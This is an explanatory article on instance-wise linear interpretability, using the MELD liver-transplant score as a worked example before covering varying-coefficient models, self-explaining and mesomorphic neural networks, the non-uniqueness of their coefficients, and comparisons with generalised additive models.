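# Instance-wise linear interpretability: nonlinear models whose every prediction is a weighted sum of features

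## How a linear model is read

A machine learning model has instance-wise linear interpretability if each of its predictions is a weighted sum, meaning a set of numbers that are each multiplied by a weight and then added together. The weights can differ from one input to the next, so the model as a whole can be complicated and nonlinear. Researchers want such models because people are used to reading the weighted sums in ordinary linear models as explanations.

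A prediction model is a rule that turns a description of a case (a patient, a house, a photograph) into a number, such as a risk or a price. In a linear model, the rule is a weighted sum of numbers called *features*. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, its *coefficient*, and the product is that feature's *contribution* to the prediction. Most linear models also add a constant, the *intercept*, which is the prediction for a case whose features all equal zero.

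### One patient, term by term

Transplant organisations rank patients who are waiting for a liver with a formula of this kind, the Model for End-stage Liver Disease, or MELD. A higher score means a higher risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. The original version needs three blood values: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears away; and the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. De Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, give the equation, with creatinine and bilirubin in milligrams per decilitre and "ln" for the natural logarithm:

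score = 6.43 + 9.57 · ln(creatinine) + 3.78 · ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 · ln(INR)

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, used this equation until 25 March 2025, when it switched to a four-variable successor, according to its *reMELD-Na calculator*. The older formula is easier to work through by hand, so this example applies it to a patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 4.0 and an INR of 1.5.

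| Term | Blood value | Feature (its logarithm) | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.0 | 0.693 | 9.57 | 6.63 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 | 1.386 | 3.78 | 5.24 |
| INR | 1.5 | 0.405 | 11.20 | 4.54 |
| Intercept | | | | 6.43 |
| **Score** | | | | **22.84** |

The INR has the largest coefficient but, for this patient, the smallest contribution. The contributions explain why this patient scored 22.84, because each is the amount a feature adds to the score, whereas a coefficient is the rate at which the score changes with that feature.

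The features here are logarithms of the blood values, so the score is linear in the features but not in the raw measurements. Raising creatinine from 1 to 2 adds 6.63 points, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 3.88. The function that turns a raw input x into its features is called a *feature map*, written h(x). MELD's feature map also clips the blood values. Any of the three values below 1.0 counts as 1.0, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0, so creatinine contributes at most 13.27 points.

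### Why people call this interpretable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, call the linear model "arguably interpretable" for three reasons. First, its features are anchored in observations. Creatinine, for example, is measured in a blood sample, and a second laboratory can check it. Second, each coefficient converts its feature's value into a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. Third, the terms add up without interacting, so a reader can interpret the creatinine term without knowing anything about bilirubin.

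To work out a model's prediction, a reader must know how the model combines the contributions of its features. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, imagine someone who knows exactly how a model turns age into one risk factor and blood pressure into another, but not whether it adds or multiplies the two. That person cannot work out a single prediction. A linear model always adds the factors.

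This gives the usual reading of a coefficient, which *NIMO* (2025) describes as the additive effect of a feature on the output while all other features stay fixed. Doubling a patient's creatinine adds 6.63 points whatever the other two values are, provided creatinine stays between 1 and 4. In real patients the blood values tend to change together, which makes "all else fixed" harder to apply. The coefficient also describes the formula rather than the body. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which would lower the score without improving the kidneys. To prevent this, MELD sets creatinine to 4.0 for every patient who has dialysis twice a week, whatever the laboratory measured.

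*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls it "inaccurate and often misleading" to describe linear models as intrinsically interpretable, since an equation that a specialist reads at a glance can be close to a black box for a lay person. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) objects that if a simple structure were enough, any simple model would qualify. Both objections seem fair, but they concern the reader's understanding, not whether the coefficients describe the model correctly. The 2022 paper holds that the coefficients are the model, at least once the features share a common scale. How much a person gets out of them depends on what the features are and how many there are. Merry and colleagues argue that a large regression may fail to be explainable where a sparse neural network succeeds.

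### Scores and probabilities

Many models have to predict a probability, but a weighted sum can be below 0 or above 1. *Logistic regression* still computes a weighted sum s, then converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is always between 0 and 1. The sum s is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the features' contributions add up to the log-odds rather than to the probability.

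Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, show that the same coefficient can change two people's predicted probabilities by different amounts. Alice has a predicted risk of 10% and Bob one of 25%. Both learn that a feature has the coefficient 1.61, so one more unit of it multiplies the odds by five. That unit changes both scores equally, but it raises Alice's risk by about 26 points, to 36%, and Bob's by 37.5 points, to 62.5%. If the line between low and high risk is at 50%, only Bob crosses it.

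They also tested whether professionals can do this conversion in their heads. They analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, who saw the coefficients of two-variable models and a starting prediction, then judged how the output would move when one input changed. For the logistic models, the most common answer about the size of the change was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. When the same models were rebuilt so that the coefficients act directly on the probability, most answers were right, and the success rate was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher. For the direction of the change, the gap was only 3 to 16 points. Participants weren't told which models were logistic, and some might have done better if they had been, but people who receive only a list of coefficients as an explanation often aren't told either.

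### Where zero lies

Coefficients depend on units. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a formula for a car's horsepower in which top speed has the coefficient 2.466, engine displacement 0.063 and length −13.13. Length looks like the dominant variable only because it is measured in metres. In centimetres, its coefficient would be −0.1313. The contribution of length would not change, because the measurement would be a hundred times larger and the coefficient a hundred times smaller.

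A feature's contribution depends on where its zero point lies. MELD uses the logarithm of creatinine, so multiplying creatinine by a factor to change its unit adds a constant to the logarithm and shifts the feature's zero point. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and *Cholesterol esterification in plasma as a biomarker for liver function* gives the factor for converting those readings into MELD's units, 0.01131. In micromoles per litre, the patient's creatinine of 2.0 becomes about 177, and its logarithm goes from 0.69 to 5.18. To keep everyone's score the same, the coefficient has to stay at 9.57 and the intercept has to drop from 6.43 to about −36.5. Creatinine's contribution then rises from 6.63 points to 49.5, even though the patient and the score are unchanged.

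*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this. Adding a constant m to a feature x with coefficient w, and subtracting w·m from the intercept b, leaves the output unchanged: w(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b. But the feature's contribution grows by w·m. The paper compares two versions of a classifier for images of handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The two gave identical outputs, and the output responded identically to small changes in each pixel. But maps that multiplied each pixel's value by that response differed between the two versions. When the constant was a picture of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the resulting explanation of a digit.

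The usual remedy is to measure each feature from a reference value. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, define a contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so any constant added to the feature cancels out. A baseline, the prediction for a case with average features, replaces the intercept. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, do the same because lay readers find an intercept confusing when a case with all features at zero makes no sense.

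This remedy requires someone to pick the reference. Suppose the liver patient's doctor compares the patient with another who has a creatinine of 1.0, a bilirubin of 2.0 and the same INR of 1.5. The other patient scores 13.59, which is 9.25 points lower. Creatinine accounts for 6.63 points of the difference and bilirubin for 2.62. The INR, which contributed 4.54 points in the table, now contributes nothing. Both accounts are correct, because the INR's contribution is defined only relative to a chosen reference.

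With a sensible reference, the result can explain a single case well. Rousseeuw applies a logistic model to German loan applications and measures every term from its average. For one applicant, a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television, the model predicts a chance of success above 90%. Every term is above its average except the one for her high interest rate.

### One equation for everybody

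The linear models described so far use the same coefficients for every case, which can make their predictions inaccurate and their coefficients misleading. For example, a drug might improve a symptom score by 10 points in young patients and worsen it by 10 in old ones, while untreated patients do not change. Researchers run a trial with equal numbers of young and old patients and treat half of each group. The best-fitting linear equation with one term for the drug and one for age predicts a 5-point improvement for every young patient and a 5-point worsening for every old one, whether or not they took the drug. Every prediction is off by 5 points. The drug's coefficient is zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the drug has no effect.

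Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that when the true relationship is nonlinear, a regression coefficient is at best a weighted average of the differing slopes, and in less favourable conditions a biased version of that average. The average of +10 and −10 describes nobody. Wang and colleagues cite a less extreme example with the same structure, from house prices. An extra thousand square feet of living area is associated with a price about $63,000 higher in a small house and about $240,000 higher in one above 2,500 square feet, so a single rate would misprice at least one of the groups.

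A modeller who suspects an interaction can add it by hand, as a feature that is the product of two others. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide from the United States transplant network, lists such interaction terms among the changes in MELD 3.0, which the network scheduled for July 2023. In the formula printed in *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0*, one of these terms multiplies the logarithm of creatinine by the amount by which the patient's albumin, a blood protein, falls below 3.5. The total weight on the creatinine feature is therefore 11.14 − 1.83 · (3.5 − albumin), which is 11.14 for a patient with an albumin of 3.5 and about 8.4 for one with an albumin of 2.0. But someone has to think of each product before adding it, which is hard when thirty variables form 435 pairs and more than four thousand triples, and an image has many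 thousands of pixels.

A *neural network* finds such combinations from data. It consists of many small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an intercept, as a linear model does, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the errors on known examples.

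Two units are enough to model the drug's effect. Let *drug* be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and let *old* be 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. The first unit computes drug − old, the second computes drug + old − 1, and both replace negative results with zero. The first unit is 1 only for treated young patients, and the second is 1 only for treated old patients. Ten times the first minus ten times the second gives the right answer for all four groups.

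However, no weight in this network acts as a coefficient. The drug enters both units with the weight +1, but its effect is +10 in one patient and −10 in another, depending on which unit is active. A reader can trace this on paper for two units, but the digit classifier of Kindermans and colleagues has three layers of 1,024 units, with more than a million weights between one of these layers and the next.

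For any one patient, though, the small network's answer is a linear equation, 10 · drug for a young patient and −10 · drug for an old one. Only the switch between the two is nonlinear. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built on this by letting the coefficients depend on the input, and *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) describes a recent system that computes a separate linear score for each case. Can each prediction still be read like a linear model if the whole model is nonlinear? A doctor who reads a MELD score relies on an equation that is the same for the next patient, but these models may give the next patient a different one.

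## A separate linear equation for each input

A model is *instance-wise linear* if its output has the form

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x) + b(x)

Here x is one input, such as a patient's blood values, and f(x) is the model's output for it. The feature map h(x) turns the input into a list of k features, and θ(x) is a list of k coefficients, one per feature. The dot is shorthand for multiplying each coefficient by its feature and adding up the products. The last term, b(x), is an optional intercept. In full, the equation reads

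f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x) + b(x)

An ordinary linear model has the same equation with constants in place of θ(x) and b(x). The small drug network fits the form too, with the drug as its only feature and a coefficient that depends on the patient's age. In MELD 3.0, the patient's albumin changes the coefficient of creatinine. If a model predicts a probability, f(x) usually stands for the score, such as the log-odds, that is converted into that probability.

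### From local regression to neural networks

Statisticians fitted separate equations at separate points long before anyone did it with neural networks. In *local regression*, they predict the value at each point by fitting a new simple equation to the data, with the most weight on nearby observations. Cleveland and Devlin (1988) trace the idea to Macaulay's 1931 work on time series, and its use in general regression to papers by Watson, Stone and Cleveland from 1964 to 1979. The method was attractive because it could follow curves whose shape nobody had specified in advance.

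A *varying-coefficient model* keeps a fixed set of features but lets their coefficients depend on another variable. Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models*, write it as

Y = a₁(U)X₁ + … + aₚ(U)Xₚ + error

where the X's are the features and U is the variable that controls the coefficients. They credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with the work that first explored the potential of such models. Their own example relates daily hospital admissions in Hong Kong in 1994 and 1995 to levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and dust. U is time, so the model can describe how the association between dust and admissions changed over the two years. To estimate the coefficients for a given day, Fan and Zhang use local regression, giving nearby days more weight.

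In this model, U is separate from the features. Days close together have almost the same coefficients but different pollution levels, so the data can determine the coefficients. Raising the dust level on a given day by one unit changes the prediction by exactly that day's dust coefficient. Neither property is guaranteed if the coefficients depend on the features they multiply.

Most neural versions do not keep this separation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let a neural network compute θ(x) from the whole input, although Contextual Explanation Networks, which are also neural, still compute coefficients from one set of variables and apply them to another. *A point-wise linear model reveals reasons for 30-day readmission* (Yamashita, Shibahara and Kuwata, 2020) describes a network built at Hitachi that generates a separate logistic regression for each heart failure patient to predict whether the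 patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

Yamashita and colleagues started from the fact that the last layer of an ordinary neural network is a linear model with the same coefficients for every patient. Its features, however, are numbers computed inside the network, and nobody knows what they mean. The researchers therefore designed their network to compute separate coefficients for each patient, which then multiply the patient's original variables.

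The first version failed on a toy problem, separating a small circle of points from a larger circle around it. It tailored a set of coefficients to every training point and did not find the boundary between the circles. The revised version solved this by multiplying the network's coefficients by a second list of weights, the same for every input. Apart from an optional cap on the resulting values, this does not let the model represent any new functions, because the network's last layer could absorb the fixed weights. The improvement presumably comes from how training proceeds.

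*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* describes TICL³, a system from October 2026 that returns to local regression. TICL³ first fits one linear model to the whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds up to 400 similar training cases, fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them, and adds the two sets of coefficients. A large pretrained network determines which cases count as similar and supplies the predictions that both linear models are fitted to approximate. On ten datasets, the second step raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.9%. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained network. It beat CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, in 266 of them.

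### Any function fits the form

The equation f(x) = θ(x) · h(x) + b(x) looks like a restriction on the model, but it rules out nothing. Take any function f and any feature map h. For every input whose features are not all zero, choose the coefficients

θ(x) = f(x) h(x) / ‖h(x)‖²

where ‖h(x)‖² is the sum of the squared features, which is the same as h(x) · h(x). The weighted sum is then

θ(x) · h(x) = f(x) (h(x) · h(x)) / ‖h(x)‖² = f(x)

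so the equation reproduces f without an intercept. If all the features are zero, the weighted sum is zero whatever the coefficients are, and an intercept has to supply the output. With a free intercept there is an even simpler solution: set every coefficient to zero and let b(x) = f(x). The form then holds for every input, and no feature contributes anything.

This is why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that such a model, without further constraints, is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

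These coefficients can reveal little about how a model uses its features. Suppose a model with two raw variables as its features outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). The squared features add up to 13, so the formula gives coefficients of 12/13 and 18/13 and contributions of about 1.85 and 4.15. The contributions have the same ratio as the squared inputs, 4 to 9. This ratio would be the same for any model that outputs 6 here, including one that ignores the first variable and returns twice the second.

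### Many sets of coefficients for one model

The coefficients are also not unique. Let v be any list of numbers that is *orthogonal* to h(x), meaning that v · h(x) = 0. Adding v to the coefficients leaves the output unchanged:

(θ(x) + v) · h(x) = θ(x) · h(x)

One output gives one equation for k unknown coefficients, so k − 1 of them remain free. With 20 features, 19 coefficients could take any value, as long as the last feature was not zero and its coefficient made up the difference.

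The model f(x) = x₁x₂ multiplies its two inputs, so its output for the input (2, 3) is 6. The list (3, −2) is orthogonal to this input, since 3 · 2 − 2 · 3 = 0. If one set of coefficients gives 6 as the weighted sum of the inputs, adding multiples of (3, −2) to it produces every other set that does.

| Rule for the coefficients | Coefficients at (2, 3) | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
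| (x₂, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| (0, x₁) | (0, 2) | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| (x₂/2, x₁/2) | (1.5, 1) | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| (−x₂, 2x₁) | (−3, 4) | −6 and 12 | 6 |

Every rule in the table gives the right product for every input, and its coefficients change smoothly. Yet a reader would conclude from the first row that x₁ is responsible for the whole output, from the second that it is irrelevant, and from the last that it lowers the result. The even split in the third row looks fairest because multiplication treats both inputs alike, but choosing it for that reason requires fairness as a criterion in addition to correctness and smoothness.

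One natural choice of coefficients is the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly by itself. The equation may then also need an intercept. At (2, 3) the gradient of x₁x₂ is (3, 2), because a small increase in x₁ raises the product by three times that increase, and a small increase in x₂ raises it by twice that increase. Multiplying each rate by its input and adding the results gives 6 + 6 = 12. The actual output is 6, so the equation needs an intercept of −6, which makes it 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6.

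None of the rules in the table gives the gradient, because changing an input also changes the coefficients. Under the rule (0, x₁), for example, the coefficient of x₁ is zero, but raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 still raises the output from 6 to 6.3 because it raises the coefficient of x₂. In an ordinary linear model, the number that multiplies a feature to give its contribution is also the rate at which the output changes with that feature, but in an instance-wise linear model the two can differ.

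*NIMO* describes a model that partly restores the connection between a feature's coefficient and the rate at which the prediction changes with that feature. The model computes each coefficient only from the other features, so changing a feature doesn't change its own coefficient but can still change the others. The coefficient and the rate are therefore guaranteed to be equal only for the average case, where every standardised feature is zero.

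### Conditions that give the form content

Researchers who build these models add conditions to the linear equation. In their formal definition, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require that the features be few and understandable, and that similar inputs receive similar coefficients, which is called stability. Another condition is that the equation itself makes the prediction, so there is no question of whether the explanation matches the model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* uses this condition to distinguish TICL³ from methods that explain a model after it is built. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024) also let the equation make the prediction, but they expect stability to emerge from training without a penalty to enforce it.

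| Source | Equation makes the prediction | Stable coefficients | Few terms matter | Understandable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Yes | Required, with a penalty in training | Required | Required |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Yes | Observed on toy data | Optional penalty on the coefficients | The patient's original variables |
| Kadra and colleagues | Yes | Expected to emerge | Penalty on the coefficients | The columns of the data table |
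| *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* | Yes | Measured afterwards | Penalty on the coefficients | The columns of the data table |

The conditions only partly narrow the choice. All four rules for x₁x₂ can make the prediction themselves, and all are stable, meaning that a small change in the input changes the coefficients only a little. Requiring few terms would leave the two rules that credit a single variable and exclude the even split. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's training penalty is stricter because it pushes the coefficients towards the gradient. No rule without an intercept can satisfy it exactly for x₁x₂, since the gradient times the input always equals twice the output.

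### Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks

The Interpretable Mesomorphic Network (IMN), which Kadra and colleagues presented in 2024, is a complete example of such a model. "Mesomorphic" is a chemistry term for an intermediate phase of matter, such as a liquid crystal, and here it refers to a model that is both deep and linear.

IMN works on tables in which each row is a case and each column a feature. Its main part is a *hypernetwork*, a neural network whose output is the coefficients of another model. For each row, the hypernetwork produces one list of coefficients and one intercept per class. With 20 columns and two classes, that makes 42 numbers. IMN then computes a weighted sum for each class c,

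z_c(x) = θ_c(x) · x + b_c(x)

and turns the sums into probabilities by dividing e^(z_c) by the total of these values over all classes. As in logistic regression, the contributions add up to the score z_c, not to the probability. There is also some extra freedom here, because adding the same numbers to every class's coefficients leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the following sum small over the training rows, written here for a model with a single output:

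Σₙ [ error(yₙ, f(xₙ)) + λ (|b(xₙ)| + Σⱼ |θⱼ(xₙ)|) ]

The first term measures how far the prediction f(xₙ) is from the correct answer yₙ. The second, an *L1 penalty*, adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and the intercept, and λ sets its strength. L1 penalties tend to push many coefficients to zero. The training data contain correct answers but no correct coefficients, so the error term depends on the coefficients only through the weighted sum. All rows share one hypernetwork, and a new row needs only a single pass through it, with no separate fitting.

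Kadra and colleagues explain a prediction using each feature's contribution, θⱼ(x)xⱼ. They justify this as the change in the output when the feature becomes zero, which is its average value because they standardise the features. But the calculation holds the coefficients fixed, and the hypernetwork would compute new ones if the feature actually changed. In the multiplication example, with the coefficients fixed at (3, 0), setting x₂ to zero appears to have no effect, although the true product would drop from 6 to 0.

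Kadra and colleagues tested IMN on 35 classification datasets from the AutoML benchmark, with 690 to 539,383 rows. They compared models by AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). IMN ranked significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees. It did not differ significantly from CatBoost or from TabResNet, an ordinary neural network with almost the same architecture.

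The advantage over logistic regression varied a lot between datasets. On positions from the game jungle chess, the AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.991. On census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, it rose only from 0.901 to 0.913, and on a small blood donation dataset it fell from 0.729 to 0.710. Separate equations help where the effects of features differ between cases.

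Another experiment compared the quality of IMN's explanations with those of seven explanation methods and a random baseline. It used five measures and XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets whose generating process is known. IMN came first or tied for first in 7 of the 15 comparisons, as did Kernel SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by querying a trained model with many altered inputs.

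Five of IMN's seven wins were on the dataset generated by a single linear equation, where a separate equation for each input isn't needed. On the two nonlinear datasets, it won only on *infidelity*, which compares the model's response to changes in the input with the response the explanation predicts. *Faithfulness* checks whether removing the features with large contributions changes the prediction most. On this metric, IMN scored 0.621 and 0.841 on the two nonlinear datasets, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.970 and 0.990. Most of the competing methods explained the predictions of a TabResNet, while IMN's explanations were of its own predictions, so the scores also reflect differences between the models.

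IMN is much faster, however. Explaining the census dataset took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP applied to TabResNet. Averaging the absolute contributions over all rows also gives a ranking of the features for a whole dataset. Odour ranked first for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms, which is plausible because odour alone gives more than 98.5% accuracy.

Kadra and colleagues say that IMN learns similar equations for neighbouring inputs. They checked this on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, which IMN classified without error. They used each point's equation to classify its nearest neighbours from both classes. Accuracy was 84% with 10 neighbours from each class, and fell to 78% with 50 and 77% with 200.

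This is well above guessing, and the test is demanding because it includes points from both classes. But even with 10 neighbours, the equation misclassified 16% of them, and IMN classified those same points correctly using each point's own equation.

The authors also adapted IMN to photographs by having the hypernetwork produce a coefficient for every pixel value. This version reached 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary version of the same network. *ECG-IMN* (2026) applies the design to electrocardiograms with twelve leads and 500 or 1,000 measurements per lead. Each column of a table usually has a meaning of its own, unlike a single pixel or ECG measurement.

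### Which coefficients training finds

Many sets of coefficients can give the same prediction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing in IMN's original training method makes it find meaningful ones. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. For the input (2, 4), the correct output is 14, and the obvious coefficients are 1 and 3. But the hypernetwork could produce 7 and 0, which also give 14.

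Hammer and colleagues say the L1 penalty makes such solutions more likely. A short calculation supports them, although not for the pair in the example. If a weighted sum equals s, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at least |s| divided by the largest absolute feature value. They reach this minimum when all the weight is on the feature with that largest value. For the input (2, 4), the coefficients 0 and 3.5 therefore have the smallest possible penalty, 3.5, compared with 4 for the true coefficients and 7 for the example pair.

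The intercept behaves like the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. If every other feature is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the penalty is smallest when the intercept equals the whole prediction and all other coefficients are zero.

Hammer and colleagues found almost exactly this when they trained IMN, with a simple network as its hypernetwork, on data generated from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. They looked at the equation for an arbitrarily chosen input, (−0.095, −0.333).

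| | True local equation | IMN | IMN with an added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

They use "true" to mean that the coefficients equal the gradient. IMN predicted well, with an average squared error of 0.0115, close to the 0.0100 that the noise makes unavoidable, but a reader of its equation would have concluded that neither variable mattered. Adding the penalty for equations that fail at nearby points brought the coefficients close to the gradient with almost no loss of accuracy. The problem was milder with TabResNet, the network that Kadra and colleagues used, which gave coefficients of 0.488 and 0.702 without the penalty.

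Something similar happened in a variant of TICL³ that prepares its local equations in advance. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* reports that this variant has a much stronger L1 penalty than the main version and no penalty on the intercept. On real data, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero in 43.8% of cases. Its accuracy on one large benchmark was still 85.5%, compared with 85.6% for the main version. A working system can therefore use the solution with zero coefficients and a free intercept without a noticeable drop in accuracy.

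Hammer and colleagues also reran IMN on XAI-Bench. On the dataset with abrupt steps, its contributions had a correlation of 0.34 with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among features. Kadra and colleagues had reported 0.875. Hammer and colleagues chose the strength of the L1 penalty for predictive accuracy alone, which may account for part of the gap. With the added penalty, the correlation rose to 0.81.

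Later comparisons of accuracy are mixed. *NIMO* tested several models on artificial data with only 200 training examples. With ten features, IMN had a mean squared error of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for an ordinary neural network, 3.34 for a linear model and 0.20 for NIMO itself. The data followed the same pattern as NIMO's equation, which probably helped NIMO. Hammer and colleagues used seven real datasets that they chose because standard methods do relatively poorly on them. IMN's average AUROC was 0.808, or 0.818 with the added penalty, while logistic regression, which uses one equation for every input, averaged 0.820.

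## How this differs from one linear model for all inputs

Using a separate equation for each input does not always improve accuracy, and it limits what a reader can conclude from a coefficient, which accuracy scores don't measure. A global linear model uses the same coefficients for every input, so a reader can say "a year of age adds 0.3 points" about everyone, including people the model has not scored yet. If the coefficient comes from an instance-wise linear model, the reader can only say that a year of age counted for 0.3 points in this person's equation.

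### Two people, two equations

Suppose a model scores the risk of a disease from two features: age, in years above 50, and blood pressure, in steps of 10 above 120. Maria is 60 with a blood pressure of 140, and Jonas is 70 with a blood pressure of 150.

| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Years above 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Coefficient of age | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Contribution of age | +3 | −4 |
| Blood pressure steps above 120 | 2 | 3 |
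| Coefficient of blood pressure | +1 | +4 |
| Contribution of blood pressure | +2 | +12 |
| **Score** | **5** | **8** |

Both equations give the model's output exactly, but they don't give a single explanation for why Jonas scores 3 points more. With Maria's coefficients, his ten extra years add 3 points, his higher blood pressure adds 1, and the switch to his own equation subtracts 1. With his coefficients, the extra years subtract 2 points, the blood pressure adds 4, and the switch adds 1. The age difference therefore counts as +3 or −2, depending on whose coefficients are used. A global linear model uses one equation for everyone, so each feature's share of the difference is fixed.

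An instance-wise model is also harder to audit. An auditor can check whether a global linear model ever penalises older people by reading one coefficient. Maria's and Jonas's equations apply only to them, and a third person's age coefficient could be +5. To rule that out, the auditor would have to study the network that produces the coefficients.

Suppose a clerk recorded Maria's age wrongly and she is really 58. Under a global coefficient of 0.3, she can work out that her score should drop by 0.6. In the instance-wise model, the correction may change both of her coefficients, so somebody has to run the model again to find her new score. Such errors are common enough to matter. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS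 needs more than 130 entries, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error.

Some explanations of a single prediction also apply to other people. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require an explanation to agree with the model's predictions on past cases. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes one from a credit dataset: the model predicted default for all 594 people whose external risk estimate was at most 63 and whose credit records went back at most 48 months on average. A rejected applicant can check this against the other 593. The explanation summarises the predictions but doesn't show how the model computed them.

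### Curves that everyone shares

A model can be nonlinear and still have one rule for everybody. The *generalised additive model*, or GAM, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, gives each variable a fixed curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₖ(xₖ)

The original MELD score is a GAM in the raw blood values. Its curve for creatinine is flat up to 1, rises with the logarithm of creatinine from 1 to 4, and is flat above 4. Rudin (2025) gives another example in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The risk that a person commits another crime should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot do.

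Every GAM also fits the instance-wise linear form. For any xⱼ other than zero, choose the coefficient

θⱼ(x) = (sⱼ(xⱼ) − sⱼ(0)) / xⱼ

and put the constants sⱼ(0) into the intercept. If xⱼ is zero, its term is zero whatever the coefficient is. Suppose the curve for age is s(x) = x²/100, with x again in years above 50. A person of 60 gets the coefficient 0.1 and a contribution of 1. A person of 30 gets the coefficient −0.2 and a contribution of 4. These coefficients have opposite signs, as Maria's and Jonas's do, yet one printed curve gives the contribution for every age. It can do so because the coefficient of age depends on age alone.

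Shared curves make comparisons straightforward again, because the same equation scores everyone. The difference between two people's scores is the difference in each curve's height at their two values, added up over the variables. *NIMO* objects that such curves cannot summarize the effect for the whole population, because it still depends on the input. A curve is not a single number, but the set of curves describes the model completely, which a single number per variable couldn't do.

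The reader still has to distinguish a feature's overall trend from its weight in an individual case. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) fit a GAM to synthetic Covid-19 data. Lung capacity has a positive weight overall but a negative one for the patient they single out.

Statisticians traditionally build the curves from *splines*, short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. *Explainable boosting machines* (EBMs) build them by cycling through the variables and making many small corrections. *Neural additive models* (NAMs) train a small neural network for each variable and add up the outputs.

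None of this helps in the drug example, because treatment and age group take only two values each, and a straight line fits two points as well as any curve. A GA²M, which is a GAM with additional terms for pairs of variables, solves the problem with one term for drug and age together, but such terms are harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that EBMs and a similar method produce pairwise surfaces too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it predicted about as well as standard GAMs and nearly as well as GA²Ms.

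### Averages that hide opposite effects

Averaging the coefficients, the obvious way to summarise thousands of separate equations, can cancel out opposite effects. In the drug example, the +10 for the young and the −10 for the old average to zero, as they did in the single linear equation.

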